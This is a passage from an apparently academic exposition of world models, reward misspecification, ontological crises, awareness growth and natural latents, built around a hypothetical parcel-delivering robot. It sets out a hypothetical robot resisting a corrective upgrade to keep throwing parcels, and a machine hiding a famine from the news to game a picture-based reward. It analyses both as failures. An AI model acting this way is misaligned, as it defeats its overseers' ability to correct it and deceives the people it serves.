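where V is the variance of the update from one trajectory and ∇B is how the total reward bias changes with the policy. A bias that is the same for every policy does no harm, like the subtracted term in a difference utility. The parcel robot's bias is zero for carried parcels and 16.5 for thrown ones, so it pushes the robot towards throwing however many deliveries it imagines.

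More data may not help either. In a synthetic test by Timor and colleagues, doubling the data roughly halved the reward predictor's error but cut the dynamics model's error by only about 7%. However, their reward predictor was given the full state. With more data of the same kind, a predictor given only "delivered" would still estimate 8.5, just more precisely.

### Objective mismatch

Engineers usually train a world model to predict well and then use it to choose actions. *Objective mismatch* is the gap between these two aims. A model can improve its predictions in ways that make no difference to any decision, or get worse at the few predictions that matter.

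If no camera ever records the inside of the parcels, a model can predict every future image perfectly without distinguishing broken contents from intact ones. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) makes the general point that an internal state can contain everything needed to predict observations and still lack distinctions that affect reward. An exact probability distribution over the true states of the world, together with correct models of the dynamics and reward, would be enough to predict both observations and reward, but learned models only approximate this.

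Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, compared prediction error with planning success in a recent model that predicts internal representations instead of pixels. They trained it for five more epochs (passes through the data) on three simulated tasks. On PushT, which involves pushing a block into position, the first epoch reduced prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four epochs reduced the error by another 11%, but success stayed about the same. Across the 15 versions of the model saved after the first epoch or later, the correlation between prediction error and success was −0.01.

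Where training data were sparse, success started at only 80% and also stopped improving after the first epoch, so being near the maximum doesn't seem to explain the plateau. On another task, navigating between two rooms, a 93% reduction in error left success 0.7 points lower, which is well within the noise. Each evaluation could detect only differences of roughly 4 to 7 points, so small gains may have gone unnoticed.

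In Smolyanskiy and Shock's experiments, the planner's performance collapsed in five of eight training runs with identical code, while the model's predictions kept improving. They screened 108 summaries of the model's behaviour on recorded data, and none reliably predicted which runs would collapse. They also withdrew a claim, made in an earlier version of their paper, that their own measure could predict this. They recommend testing the planner in the environment itself, at least to a limited extent.

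*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that judging video world models mainly by image quality is a recurring mistake. *World-in-World* (2025) tested whether such models helped agents complete tasks. It found that good visuals did not guarantee success, and that how well a model responded to the agent's actions mattered more. Still, *ProWorld*'s estimated success rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones across 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 for an earlier model.

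### Value equivalence

One response to objective mismatch is to train the model on what matters for decisions. The *value* of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from it. For a given value function V, a model is *value-equivalent* to the real environment if

E_model[V(x′)] = E_world[V(x′)]

in every state, where x′ is the next state. The model can be wrong about everything else. MuZero, a system that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, works roughly this way. Its training compares predicted rewards, values and moves with their targets, and never checks whether the predicted state looks like the real one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a small model can be good enough for this purpose even if it could never reproduce the whole environment.

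Value equivalence would help the parcel robot if its training rewards were 10 for each intact parcel and −20 for each broken one, because a model that merged intact and broken parcels would predict values badly. But if the robot got 10 whenever someone scanned a parcel on arrival, breakage would have no effect on value and the model could discard it. A model trained to reconstruct images might at least keep large dents. A value-equivalent model can be relied on to represent damage only if the reward depends on it, and the reward may come from people who can't see the damage either.

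Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that the usual training method can also favour the wrong model when the model's predictions are random. The method samples one predicted next state and one real next state, then penalises the squared difference between their values. Random variation in the predictions adds to this penalty even if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

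Suppose the parcel robot's model can predict only "intact" or "broken", with values of 10 and −20. Let p be the true chance of breakage and q the model's. The two samples differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and their values are then 30 apart, so the average penalty is

900 × [p + q(1 − 2p)].

If p is below one half, the penalty is lowest when q is zero. For carried parcels, where p is 0.05, the correct model has a penalty of 85.5, while a model in which parcels never break has a penalty of 45. If throwing broke 40% of parcels instead of 60%, the robot would wrongly learn that thrown parcels never break either. It would expect a value of 20 from throwing, when the true expected value is −4.

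Voelcker and colleagues correct the method by drawing several predictions from the model and subtracting an estimate of their variance. In small random environments, this correction gave the most accurate values except where the environment was almost deterministic. It also clearly improved a MuZero-style agent on simulated humanoid tasks, but made less difference on tasks with a simulated dog. Most existing systems avoid the problem by using deterministic models. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can give the correct expected value one step ahead. For a thrown parcel with a 60% chance of breaking, such a model would have to predict some in-between state worth −8.

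### Tasks that no reward can express

The parcel robot could not learn careful carrying from any value for "delivered". *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that some tasks cannot be expressed with any *Markov reward* on a given set of states. A Markov reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. The result therefore covers rewards that penalize throwing, as well as those that only value delivery.

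One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. An agent that arrived from below should continue up, and one that arrived from the right should continue left. But the state is only the agent's position, (x, y), which doesn't include where the agent came from, so the reward can't distinguish a straight path from one that turns.

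In another example with two states and two actions, the agent should choose a different action in each state. Rewards for each action in each state can't express this requirement, as a simple version shows. The agent visits room 1 and then room 2, turning left or right in each. It earns a_L or a_R in the first room and b_L or b_R in the second. The two acceptable policies earn a_L + b_R and a_R + b_L, while the two unacceptable ones earn a_L + b_L and a_R + b_R. Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

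Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, each defined as a set of acceptable policies. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, no Markov reward could express some of these tasks. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports when none does, but it requires a complete description of the environment. A task that has a suitable reward in each of two environments may have no single reward that works in both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues give counterexamples instead of general conditions, and derives exact conditions for three classes of task: multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal.

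A designer can often solve the problem by adding information to the state. If the grid agent's state includes its last direction, the reward can be 1 for continuing straight and −1 for turning. If the state in room 2 includes the choice made in room 1, the designer can score all four policies separately.

Adding the direction of the last move to the state in a 10 × 10 grid increases the number of states from 100 to 400. Distinguishing every route of 20 moves would take about a trillion states. Timor and colleagues point out that a recurrent neural network can instead compress the past into a summary that forms part of the state. But the network learns this summary, so the summary may merge histories that the designer would tell apart.

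The parcel robot's model needs only one more state. If the model separates "delivered intact" from "delivered broken" and correctly predicts how often each occurs, carrying scores 8.5, idling 0 and throwing −16, so the robot carries its parcels. However, its old utility function has only one value for "delivered", so the robot can't use the new states until each has its own value.

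## Carrying a utility function into a new model of the world

The simplest way to value the parcel robot's two new states is to assign both 8.5, the value "delivered" had before. The robot then correctly predicts that most thrown parcels will break, but still throws them.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses the term *ontological crisis* for what happens when an agent has a utility function defined over the states of one model and then comes to believe a model with different states. De Blanc's example is an agent taught classical physics, whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. The agent then can't compute the utility of anything until it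 can translate its goal into the new model.

AIXI avoids the crisis by pursuing only its reward signal, but de Blanc wants a utility function that refers to the environment itself.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. The transition probabilities for each action x form a matrix T^x, and the observation probabilities form a matrix A. The old model has matrices T₀^x and A₀, and the new one has T₁^x and A₁. Both models have the same actions and observations, so these can be used to compare the models.

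The method looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state j, a probability φ(i | j) for each old state i. The new utility is the average of the old utilities under these probabilities:

U₁(j) = Σ φ(i | j) × U₀(i).

To find φ, de Blanc also needs a map from old states to new ones, here called ψ. The two maps should let each model simulate the other as well as possible. To predict one step of the new model using the old one, the agent translates its new state into old states with φ, applies the old transition matrix, and translates the result back with ψ. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. When the agent translates a new state with φ, the old model's observation probabilities should also be close to the new model's.

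De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q gives less probability to things that P makes likely. The best pair of maps minimises

Σ D(T₁^x ‖ ψT₀^xφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where the sums run over the actions, and each D adds up the divergences for all the starting states. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, so the sizes of the matrices don't match. This version follows the description in words.)

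The method matches states by how they behave and what they look like, and only then carries the values into the new model, so the utility function doesn't appear in this expression.

### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

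De Blanc searched for the maps with a hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps any small change that improves the fit. The program found several local optima, and the table shows the best result from ten runs. De Blanc applies the map only to the goal of standing at the right end. The last two columns show the results of applying it to two other goals.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Score if the goal was old cell 4 | Score if the goal was old cell 2 | Score if the goal was old cell 3 |
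|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The right end carries over cleanly because it looks different from every other cell in both models. An agent that wanted to stand in the second cell also has a clear best choice, but it now gives the middle cell a score of 0.503, so it would rather be in the middle cell for certain than take an even chance of the second cell or the right end. That preference comes from the fit between the two transition matrices, not from anything in the old goal.

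The old third cell was both third from the left and next to the right end. In the longer corridor these are different cells, and the map gives more weight to the one next to the right end. If the designer had meant "third from the left", the agent would end up one cell too far to the right.

The middle cell is hard to place because no four-cell corridor behaves exactly like a five-cell one. Moving right from the new middle cell always leads to new cell 4. To predict this move through the old model, the agent translates the middle cell into about equal chances of being in old cells 2 and 3, moves right, and translates the result back. This gives a probability of about 0.50 for the right end and only 0.36 for new cell 4. Translating the new middle cell into the old model and back recovers it with a probability of only 0.28. De Blanc's observation that such a round trip nearly recovers the original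 state does hold for the ends of the corridor.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change or the two models use different time steps. Two runs of the same search could also end at different local optima and give the agent different goals.

### What a map between states leaves out

A good map can preserve a bad utility function. Suppose engineers replace the vaccine machine's "cold" with "chilled" and "frozen". If the thermometer gives the same readings for both, and the cooler affects both in the same way, the best map sends both to "cold". A frozen box then scores 10, as it did before. The new model has the distinction the designer cares about, but the translated utility function doesn't use it.

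Averaging also keeps every new score between the lowest and highest old scores. If the machine discovered how to dry vaccines so that they lasted for years without cooling, it could not score the dried vaccines above 10, however much better they were for patients.

Another objection is that translation can make a utility function too coarse. Suppose an agent believes there are ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to be as far along as possible, so that U₀(x) = x. It then learns that there are 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, and that each old position covers ten new ones. If the map sends each new position to the old one that covers it, positions 90 to 99 all have utility 9, and the agent has no reason to go further than 90. Its designer would presumably prefer a utility that increases with every position, such as x/10.

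One proposed remedy gives the agent a prior over possible utility functions, which might favour functions that are simple, symmetrical or smooth (meaning that states one action apart have similar values). The agent then picks the most probable function whose mean over the ten new positions within each old position equals the old position's utility. The function (x − 4.5)/10 meets this condition and leads to the same choices as x/10.

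De Blanc's map is probabilistic, however, so it doesn't have to produce a staircase. If it matched new position 15 to old positions 1 and 2 with probability one half each, position 15 would score 1.5. The middle of the corridor gets its intermediate score the same way. Whether the scores rise smoothly depends on the map the search finds.

The prior can do something that the map can't, which is to give new states values outside the old range. For the parcel robot, the condition on averages is

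0.95a + 0.05b = 8.5,

where a is the value of an intact delivery and b the value of a broken one. The intended values, 10 and −20, satisfy it. So do 8.5 and 8.5, and so do 8 and 18, which would make the robot break parcels on purpose. The old utility function can't decide between them, so the prior has to. A preference for smoothness would point the wrong way, because a single throw turns an intact parcel into a broken one, and the two states would get similar values.

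In some cases, an agent that discovers a new model also learns how to translate the old one into it. Special relativity replaced the old rule for adding velocities, but it also showed how the new velocities relate to the old ones. An agent that learned relativity from evidence would therefore have little trouble translating a goal about the speed of a train. The parcel robot can similarly tell from its evidence which parcels it used to count as "delivered", but not how much worse a broken parcel is.

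### Savage's small worlds

Decision theorists met a version of this problem in the 1950s. In Savage's theory, an outcome should include everything the agent cares about, but a complete description would have to cover the agent's whole life. In practice, people decide in what Savage called a *small world*, which leaves out some of the distinctions in the full, or "grand", world.

In Savage's example, Jones must choose between a sedan, a convertible, and keeping the thousand dollars that either would cost. The simplest analysis treats these as three certain enjoyments. But how much Jones will enjoy a convertible depends on the weather and many other things, so its utility is an expected value over details that the small world leaves out.

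Suppose the convertible is worth 10 in a dry year and 2 in a wet one, and the sedan is worth 7 either way. Where Jones lives now, 75% of years are dry, so the convertible is worth 8 on average. But Jones has a 50% chance of moving to a city where 40% of years are dry, and the convertible would be worth 5.2 on average there. If Jones's small world has a fixed value of 8 for the convertible, Jones buys it, although its expected value is (8 + 5.2)/2 = 6.6, which is less than the sedan's 7.

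Changing the fixed value to 6.6 corrects this choice but can make another one wrong. If Jones could find out about the move before buying a car, the best plan would be to buy the convertible if staying and the sedan if moving. With a fixed value of 6.6, Jones would buy the sedan in both cases. Expected utility theory gives the same answer in a small world as in the grand world only if each coarse outcome has the right average value for the act and state in question. The parcel robot's 8.5, for example, was the right average for carrying but not for throwing.

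According to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his decision theory outside a small world, though many people who use it today treat it as the rational way to make any choice.

Savage's small world also stays fixed. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) extends the theory to agents whose states and outcomes change, and distinguishes two kinds of gaps in an agent's concepts. A planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant might fail to consider a tsunami, or might consider one without asking which direction it could come from. Either gap can affect outcomes as well as states.

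Dietrich derives rules from six axioms for how a rational agent revises its utilities and probabilities when its model changes. If two events remain in the model, their probabilities keep the same ratio. If several outcomes remain, their utilities change at most in scale and zero point. These rules preserve the agent's old preferences between things it still recognises. But if "chilled" and "frozen" replace the outcome "cold", the rule for utilities does not limit the utilities of the two new outcomes.

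### Must old beliefs and preferences survive?

Economists and philosophers call it *awareness growth* when an agent comes to consider possibilities that were missing from its model. Bayes's rule doesn't cover this, because it only shifts probability between possibilities already in the model.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the best-known account. They assume that an agent's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts it is currently considering, so its attitudes to risk stay the same after the discovery. Its beliefs follow a rule they call reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratio P(A)/P(B) the same for old possibilities A and B that exclude each other. The philosopher Richard Bradley similarly wants the agent to "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences". Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.4 to cold rain tomorrow and 0.1 to cold snow, and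 then realises that it might be misty instead. Both probabilities may have to fall to make room for mist, but Bradley thinks cold rain should remain four times as likely as cold snow.

The rule is attractive because it stops an agent from changing its mind for no reason. If learning about mist made someone prefer tea to coffee, something would seem to have gone wrong. But the rule assumes that the agent can tell which of its old possibilities are unchanged, and *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) gives two examples where this isn't clear.

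In one example, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a live-in landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give a probability of 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so the probability of "a tenant" is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. It seems natural to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and let the probability of "a tenant" rise. For example, you might give 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant, which raises the probability of "a tenant" to 0.6.

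In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side instead. Heads should stay at 0.5, and the lion should lose some of its probability to Stonehenge. The probabilities before the discovery have the same structure in both examples, but the sensible revisions differ, so no rule that uses only the old probabilities can get both right.

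The vaccine machine could face the same puzzle. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.8 to "cold" and 0.2 to "warm", and then learns of frozen boxes, to which it gives 0.1. If the old records counted frozen boxes as "cold", the machine should keep "warm" at 0.2 and split the 0.8 into 0.1 for "frozen" and 0.7 for "chilled". If the records left frozen boxes out, it should keep the ratio of chilled to warm at four to one, which gives 0.72 and 0.18.

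Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes even to possibilities they aren't conscious of. Suppose neither a frequent guest nor a first-time visitor to the flat had considered that there might be another tenant. The frequent guest would be astonished to meet one, but the first-time visitor would hardly be surprised. These hidden attitudes would determine how each of them should revise their beliefs. The explanation is plausible for flats and coins, and Mahtani doesn't extend it to radically new concepts. A machine whose model is a table of two states has no such attitudes unless its designers supply them in some other form, such as a broader prior.

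Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that the agent must settle how its possibilities have changed before any rule about probabilities can apply. In the vaccine example, the machine would have to decide what the old word "cold" referred to before extending its beliefs. This preserves the rule but leaves the hard question to the earlier step, which is also where an agent in an ontological crisis needs help.

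In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson give a different reason for rejecting reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement. They argue that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Before Einstein, physicists had views on whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. When they became aware of special relativity, their relative confidence in the two answers rightly changed. Similarly, suppose someone is wondering whether a foreign film will be a thriller or a comedy, and then realizes that the difficulty of the language matters too. They know that the cinema's owner likes simple things, and they associate simple language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely.

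A defender could answer that in each example the agent's awareness first grows without changing the ratios, and then its beliefs change in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson consider this division artificial, because nothing new happens to prompt the second change. The division is less artificial for the parcel robot, which gets new states and new data on breakages together. Either way, the robot should not keep its old preference for throwing. A rule that conserves old preferences is safe only where the new distinctions are irrelevant to them, and the agent has to work out whether they are.

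### Expecting to change one's mind

An agent can sometimes predict that its model will improve without knowing how. Steele and Stefánsson argue that an agent that expects only its awareness to grow should not expect its preferences to reverse. Suppose someone would rather go to the beach than stay at home, but predicts that they will prefer home once they have thought of every kind of weather. They would then be willing to pay now to stop themselves from changing the plan, which seems irrational because they would be paying to act on a poorer understanding. It would make more sense to adopt the expected preference now.

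By the parcel robot's old calculation, throwing parcels earns 17 per unit of time and carrying them earns 8.5. If the robot predicts that an upgrade will make it carry them, it has reason to give up as much as the difference, 8.5 per unit of time, to prevent the upgrade. Hibbard warned about this resistance to correction. A robot that followed Steele and Stefánsson's principle would instead treat the prediction as a reason to start carrying parcels now.

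However, the principle doesn't apply if the change would also transform the agent's basic values, which Steele and Stefánsson take as given. In an ontological crisis, the dispute is over whether an upgrade reveals what the robot's goal always implied or replaces that goal with another.

Karni and Vierø (2016) go a step further and let an agent assign a utility to consequences that it can't yet imagine, and that may not even exist. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, use a similar device. Their agent gives each action a a probability ξ(a) of producing something that its current beliefs can't explain, and has a single value v* for such a surprise. The value of the action is

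ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × V(a),

where V(a) is its value if nothing inexplicable happens. Suppose a familiar action is worth 8 and carries no chance of a surprise, while an unfamiliar one is worth 5 and has a 20% chance of one. The agent tries the unfamiliar action only if 0.2v* + 4 is greater than 8, so v* has to exceed 20. This can make an agent suitably curious or cautious, but v* is one number for every possible discovery. After the discovery, the agent still has to decide what the particular thing it found is worth.

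### Surprises that leave the goal alone

Many changes of model don't cause a crisis. Halpern and colleagues' paper is mainly about an agent with the wrong idea of what causes what. In one example, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. In the governor's model, a bounty leads people to hunt snakes, and hunting reduces the number of snakes from 1 to 0. The governor's utility is −2 for each unit of snakes, minus 1 for paying the bounty, so the governor expects −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people start to breed cobras for the money, some escape, and the number of snakes rises to 2, which brings the utility to −5.

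The governor had given this result a probability of zero, so updating on it with Bayes's rule would require dividing by zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent a fallback belief for every observation, including those it considers impossible. The governor's fallback is a model that includes breeding, and under that model it is best to withdraw the bounty.

The new model contains a variable that the old one lacked, but the utility formula needs no translation because it refers only to snakes and payments, which both models contain. Similarly, if the vaccine machine discovered that an open door warms the box, it would still assign 10 to "cold". A designer can therefore make a crisis less likely by defining utility in terms of things that a better model will probably still include.

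A stable utility function doesn't guarantee that an agent's behaviour will settle down. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between left and right. It is sure that one of them gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both give a reward 50% of the time. If the agent keeps choosing right, it gradually becomes convinced that left is better and switches. The same then happens with left, and the agent goes back and forth for ever.

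### Translate, start again from the purpose, or ask

The case for translation is that most of what an agent values has some counterpart in a better model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, calls this "rescuing" the utility function. If something the agent values turns out not to exist literally, the agent should value whatever most naturally plays the same role in the new model. People didn't stop caring about warmth when physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules. Rescuing works well for the right end of a corridor and any other concept that meets the conditions for translation between models. It gives no guidance when an old state splits into two that the designer would rank differently.

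Re-deriving the goal means going back to the reason for the old one, as in de Font-Reaulx's proposal for inferring unstated values. The vaccine machine could value each new state by the chance that the vaccines will work when they reach a patient. Suppose this chance is 0.95 for chilled boxes, 0.2 for warm ones and 0.1 for frozen ones. With 10 points for a working vaccine, the three states score 9.5, 2 and 1. However, the machine may get the purpose wrong. If it concluded that the cooler was there to pass inspections, its new goal would be worse than the rough one it replaced.

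De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, and building agents that do the same. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes on alignment, is less sure that people have a method to copy. As Dai sees it, people are still in ontological crises over what selfishness and suffering mean in a purely physical description of the world.

The remaining option is for the agent to defer to its makers. Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for ontological crises and, more broadly, for cases where a goal or concept that worked in one imperfect model becomes ambiguous in a broader one. Armstrong proposes that the agent consider several ways of extending its old goal, and act cautiously or ask people when these conflict.

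Suppose the parcel robot has two candidate utility functions. One assigns 8.5 to every delivery, and the other assigns 10 to an intact delivery and −20 to a broken one. Both match the old average of 8.5 for carrying and assign 0 to idling, so the robot can compare them on a common scale.

| Behaviour | All deliveries worth 8.5 | Intact 10, broken −20 | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
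| Carry | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Throw | 17 | −16 | 0.5 |
| Ask, then choose | 17 | 8.5 | 12.75 |

Considering both candidates is enough to make the robot carry its parcels. It would throw them only if it gave the first candidate a probability above about 0.74. An answer is worth up to 12.75 − 8.5 = 4.25 to this robot, but nothing to a robot that simply translated its old utility and is therefore certain of the first candidate.

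Asking works only if people can understand the question. As de Blanc notes, a programmer can assign utilities by hand only to states they can understand, and a learned model may not have such states. The robot could show its designer a broken parcel instead of a list of numbers, but that helps only with differences the designer can see.

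## Valuing what cannot be observed, and translating it between models

People can only answer questions about differences they can see, but much of what they value is not observable. Someone may care whether a stranger abroad is happy, or whether a friend who disappeared ten years ago is alive and well, and never find out. In that person's world model, the friend's welfare is a *latent variable*, a quantity the person infers from smiles, letters and news reports but never observes directly.

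A machine that tries to help this person has its own model, whose latent variables may not match the person's. The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the term *pointers problem* for the question of what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives friends, cool-looking trees and British pantomime as examples of things a person might value. People cared about such things long before anyone knew about the quantum fields that make them up, so their values can't take quantum fields as inputs.

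Suppose a person's utility is u(Z), where Z stands for the latent variables they care about. The person uses their own model to choose the action with the highest expected u(Z). A machine could plan with the same model, but it would inherit the model's mistakes. If a patient believes that bad air causes malaria, the machine would perfume the room. A machine that plans with its own, more accurate model will use a mosquito net, but that model may not contain Z, which would leave the utility function without inputs.

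People write wills, and give money to strangers whose fate they will never learn. The idea that people value only their own estimates of Z doesn't explain this, though it could explain why you want a friend to be happy and not just to look happy, since a pretence would eventually break down and upset you.

### Ranking pictures of outcomes

A machine could try to learn someone's utility by showing them pictures of possible outcomes and asking them to rank them. But the rankings depend only on what the pictures show. Suppose a machine can prevent a famine with a penalty of 3, or keep it out of the news with a penalty of 1. The person assigns a utility of −10 to a famine, but all the pictures come from news reports.

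| Action | Score learned from the pictures | Person's actual utility |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −10 | −10 |
| Keep the famine out of the news | −1 | −11 |
| Prevent the famine | −3 | −3 |

The machine hides the famine, which is the worst of the three options for the person. More pictures of this kind wouldn't help, because a world with a hidden famine produces the same news as a world with no famine. The machine could add pictures of the famine itself, but only if it already knew that the person would consider them important.

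The person could instead rank the machine's actions, putting "prevent the famine" above "hide the famine", but few real plans are labeled so clearly. If the plan is a long list of trades in the grain market, the person has to guess what the trades will do, so the ranking again depends on the person's model.

### Ghosts and depression

Some latent variables correspond to nothing real. Suppose someone wants the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy, and then learns that there are no ghosts. This seems harmless if nothing else depends on the ghosts, since there is no longer anyone to please. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, considers a harder case in which the person's reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives all depend on the ghosts. The person might abandon these rules, keep them for their own sake, or look for a new justification.

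A machine might correctly predict which of these the person would do, but Demski points out that the person may not trust their own reaction. They might want time to think, and help with the philosophy, before anyone treated that reaction as their true values.

Most people's values don't all depend on one belief, so someone who stopped believing in ghosts would probably still want to protect their family. Demski's other example, depression, is closer to ordinary life. Suppose a person wants to cure depression and thinks of it as a single hidden condition, while a machine models it as many symptoms that reinforce one another. The machine's model of the symptoms may be more accurate than the person's and still have no variable for depression.

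Demski suggests that the machine should use a model that the person would trust to track their depression better than they can themselves, as a patient might trust an expert psychiatrist. Going back to the person's cruder model would be wasteful, and the machine shouldn't just convince the person that the depression has gone. The person wouldn't need to follow every step of the translation, but would need good reasons to trust the model.

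### The diamond task

Happiness and depression are hard to define in any model. Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore posed the problem with the simpler goal of making as much diamond as possible. A diamond consists of carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. If engineers write a model that contains atoms and bonds, they can also write a utility function that counts the carbon atoms bonded this way.

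However, nobody chooses a learned model's ontology, and none of the numbers in its internal state is labelled "carbon". *Ontology identification* is the task of finding which parts of such a model represent diamond, or anything else a designer cares about.

Training a machine on examples doesn't ensure that it values the object itself rather than how the object appears in the data. If a machine learns from photographs of diamonds, its goal could be diamond or anything that looks like diamond in a photograph, including glass, which is easier to make. Adding X-ray measurements would rule out glass, but the machine could still learn to value the X-ray reading itself.

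Even if the designer finds the right variable, the machine may later adopt a model that describes atoms as made of protons and neutrons. Every carbon atom has six protons, but some have six neutrons and others seven or eight. The original definition doesn't mention neutrons, so the machine has to decide whether the heavier atoms count. A designer could avoid such questions by allowing only models that come with a map back to a fixed set of atoms, but that would rule out any better model without one.

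### When one latent variable must determine another

Levine asks whether two models that make the same predictions must have variables that translate into each other, or whether an alien mind could use concepts people can't express. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem in *Natural Latents* about when an agent can be sure a translation exists, even if it doesn't know what concepts the other agent uses.

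Alice and Bob both predict two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. Alice's model explains them with a latent variable A, and Bob's with a latent variable B. The theorem assumes that the two agents give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. It also assumes *mediation*, which means that each agent's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the observables. For Alice, this is

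P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A),

and the same holds for Bob with B in place of A. Once Alice knows A, learning X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂.

Alice's variable also satisfies *redundancy* if either observable is enough to work it out, so that

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a *natural latent*. Their theorem states that Alice can guarantee that A is a function of B, whatever mediating variable Bob uses, if and only if A is a natural latent.

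To see why a natural latent is enough, fix a value of B. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent in Bob's model by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, because they are equal in Alice's model and Bob's model gives the same probabilities. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies; two fair coins, for example, would differ half the time. Each value of B therefore allows only one value of A.

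To see why redundancy is necessary, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, because X₂ provides no further information about X₁ once Bob knows X₁. For A to be a function of Bob's variable, X₁ must then determine A. Bob could equally have used X₂, so X₂ must also determine A.

The theorem has to assume mediation for Alice as well. A commenter on the online version of *Natural Latents* points out that a constant would otherwise pass the test, since it is a function of anything.

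If A and B are both natural latents, each determines the other. If B is only a mediator, it may contain extra information, so translation may be possible only from B to A. That is the direction a machine needs if A is the person's concept and B is its own, because it can then translate each value of B into a value of A and apply the person's utility function to the result. De Blanc's map also goes in this direction, from new states to old ones.

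### Temperature and coin flips

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container is approximately a natural latent. Measuring either of two small regions some distance apart gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, which satisfies redundancy. Once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in the other, which satisfies mediation. Any model that makes the same predictions about the two regions and explains the connection between them must therefore contain variables that approximately determine the temperature.

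Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in such approximations in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Suppose B satisfies mediation with an error of at most m, and either observable leaves at most r bits of uncertainty about A. Someone who knows B is then uncertain about A by at most

m + 2r.

In their numerical example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once it is known. The majority result satisfies redundancy only approximately, because the two batches occasionally have different majorities. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first.

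The theorem therefore implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority. Wentworth and Lorell note that a more careful version of the proof lowers this bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, and nearly all of it comes from coins whose bias is close to one half, where the majority could be either heads or tails.

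The majority result is not a natural latent, because it doesn't satisfy mediation. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, but "mostly heads" leaves this out. The bias approximately satisfies both conditions, since either batch is enough to estimate it well.

### How far the theorem reaches

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be worked out from either observable alone, and the observables are independent once that quantity is known.

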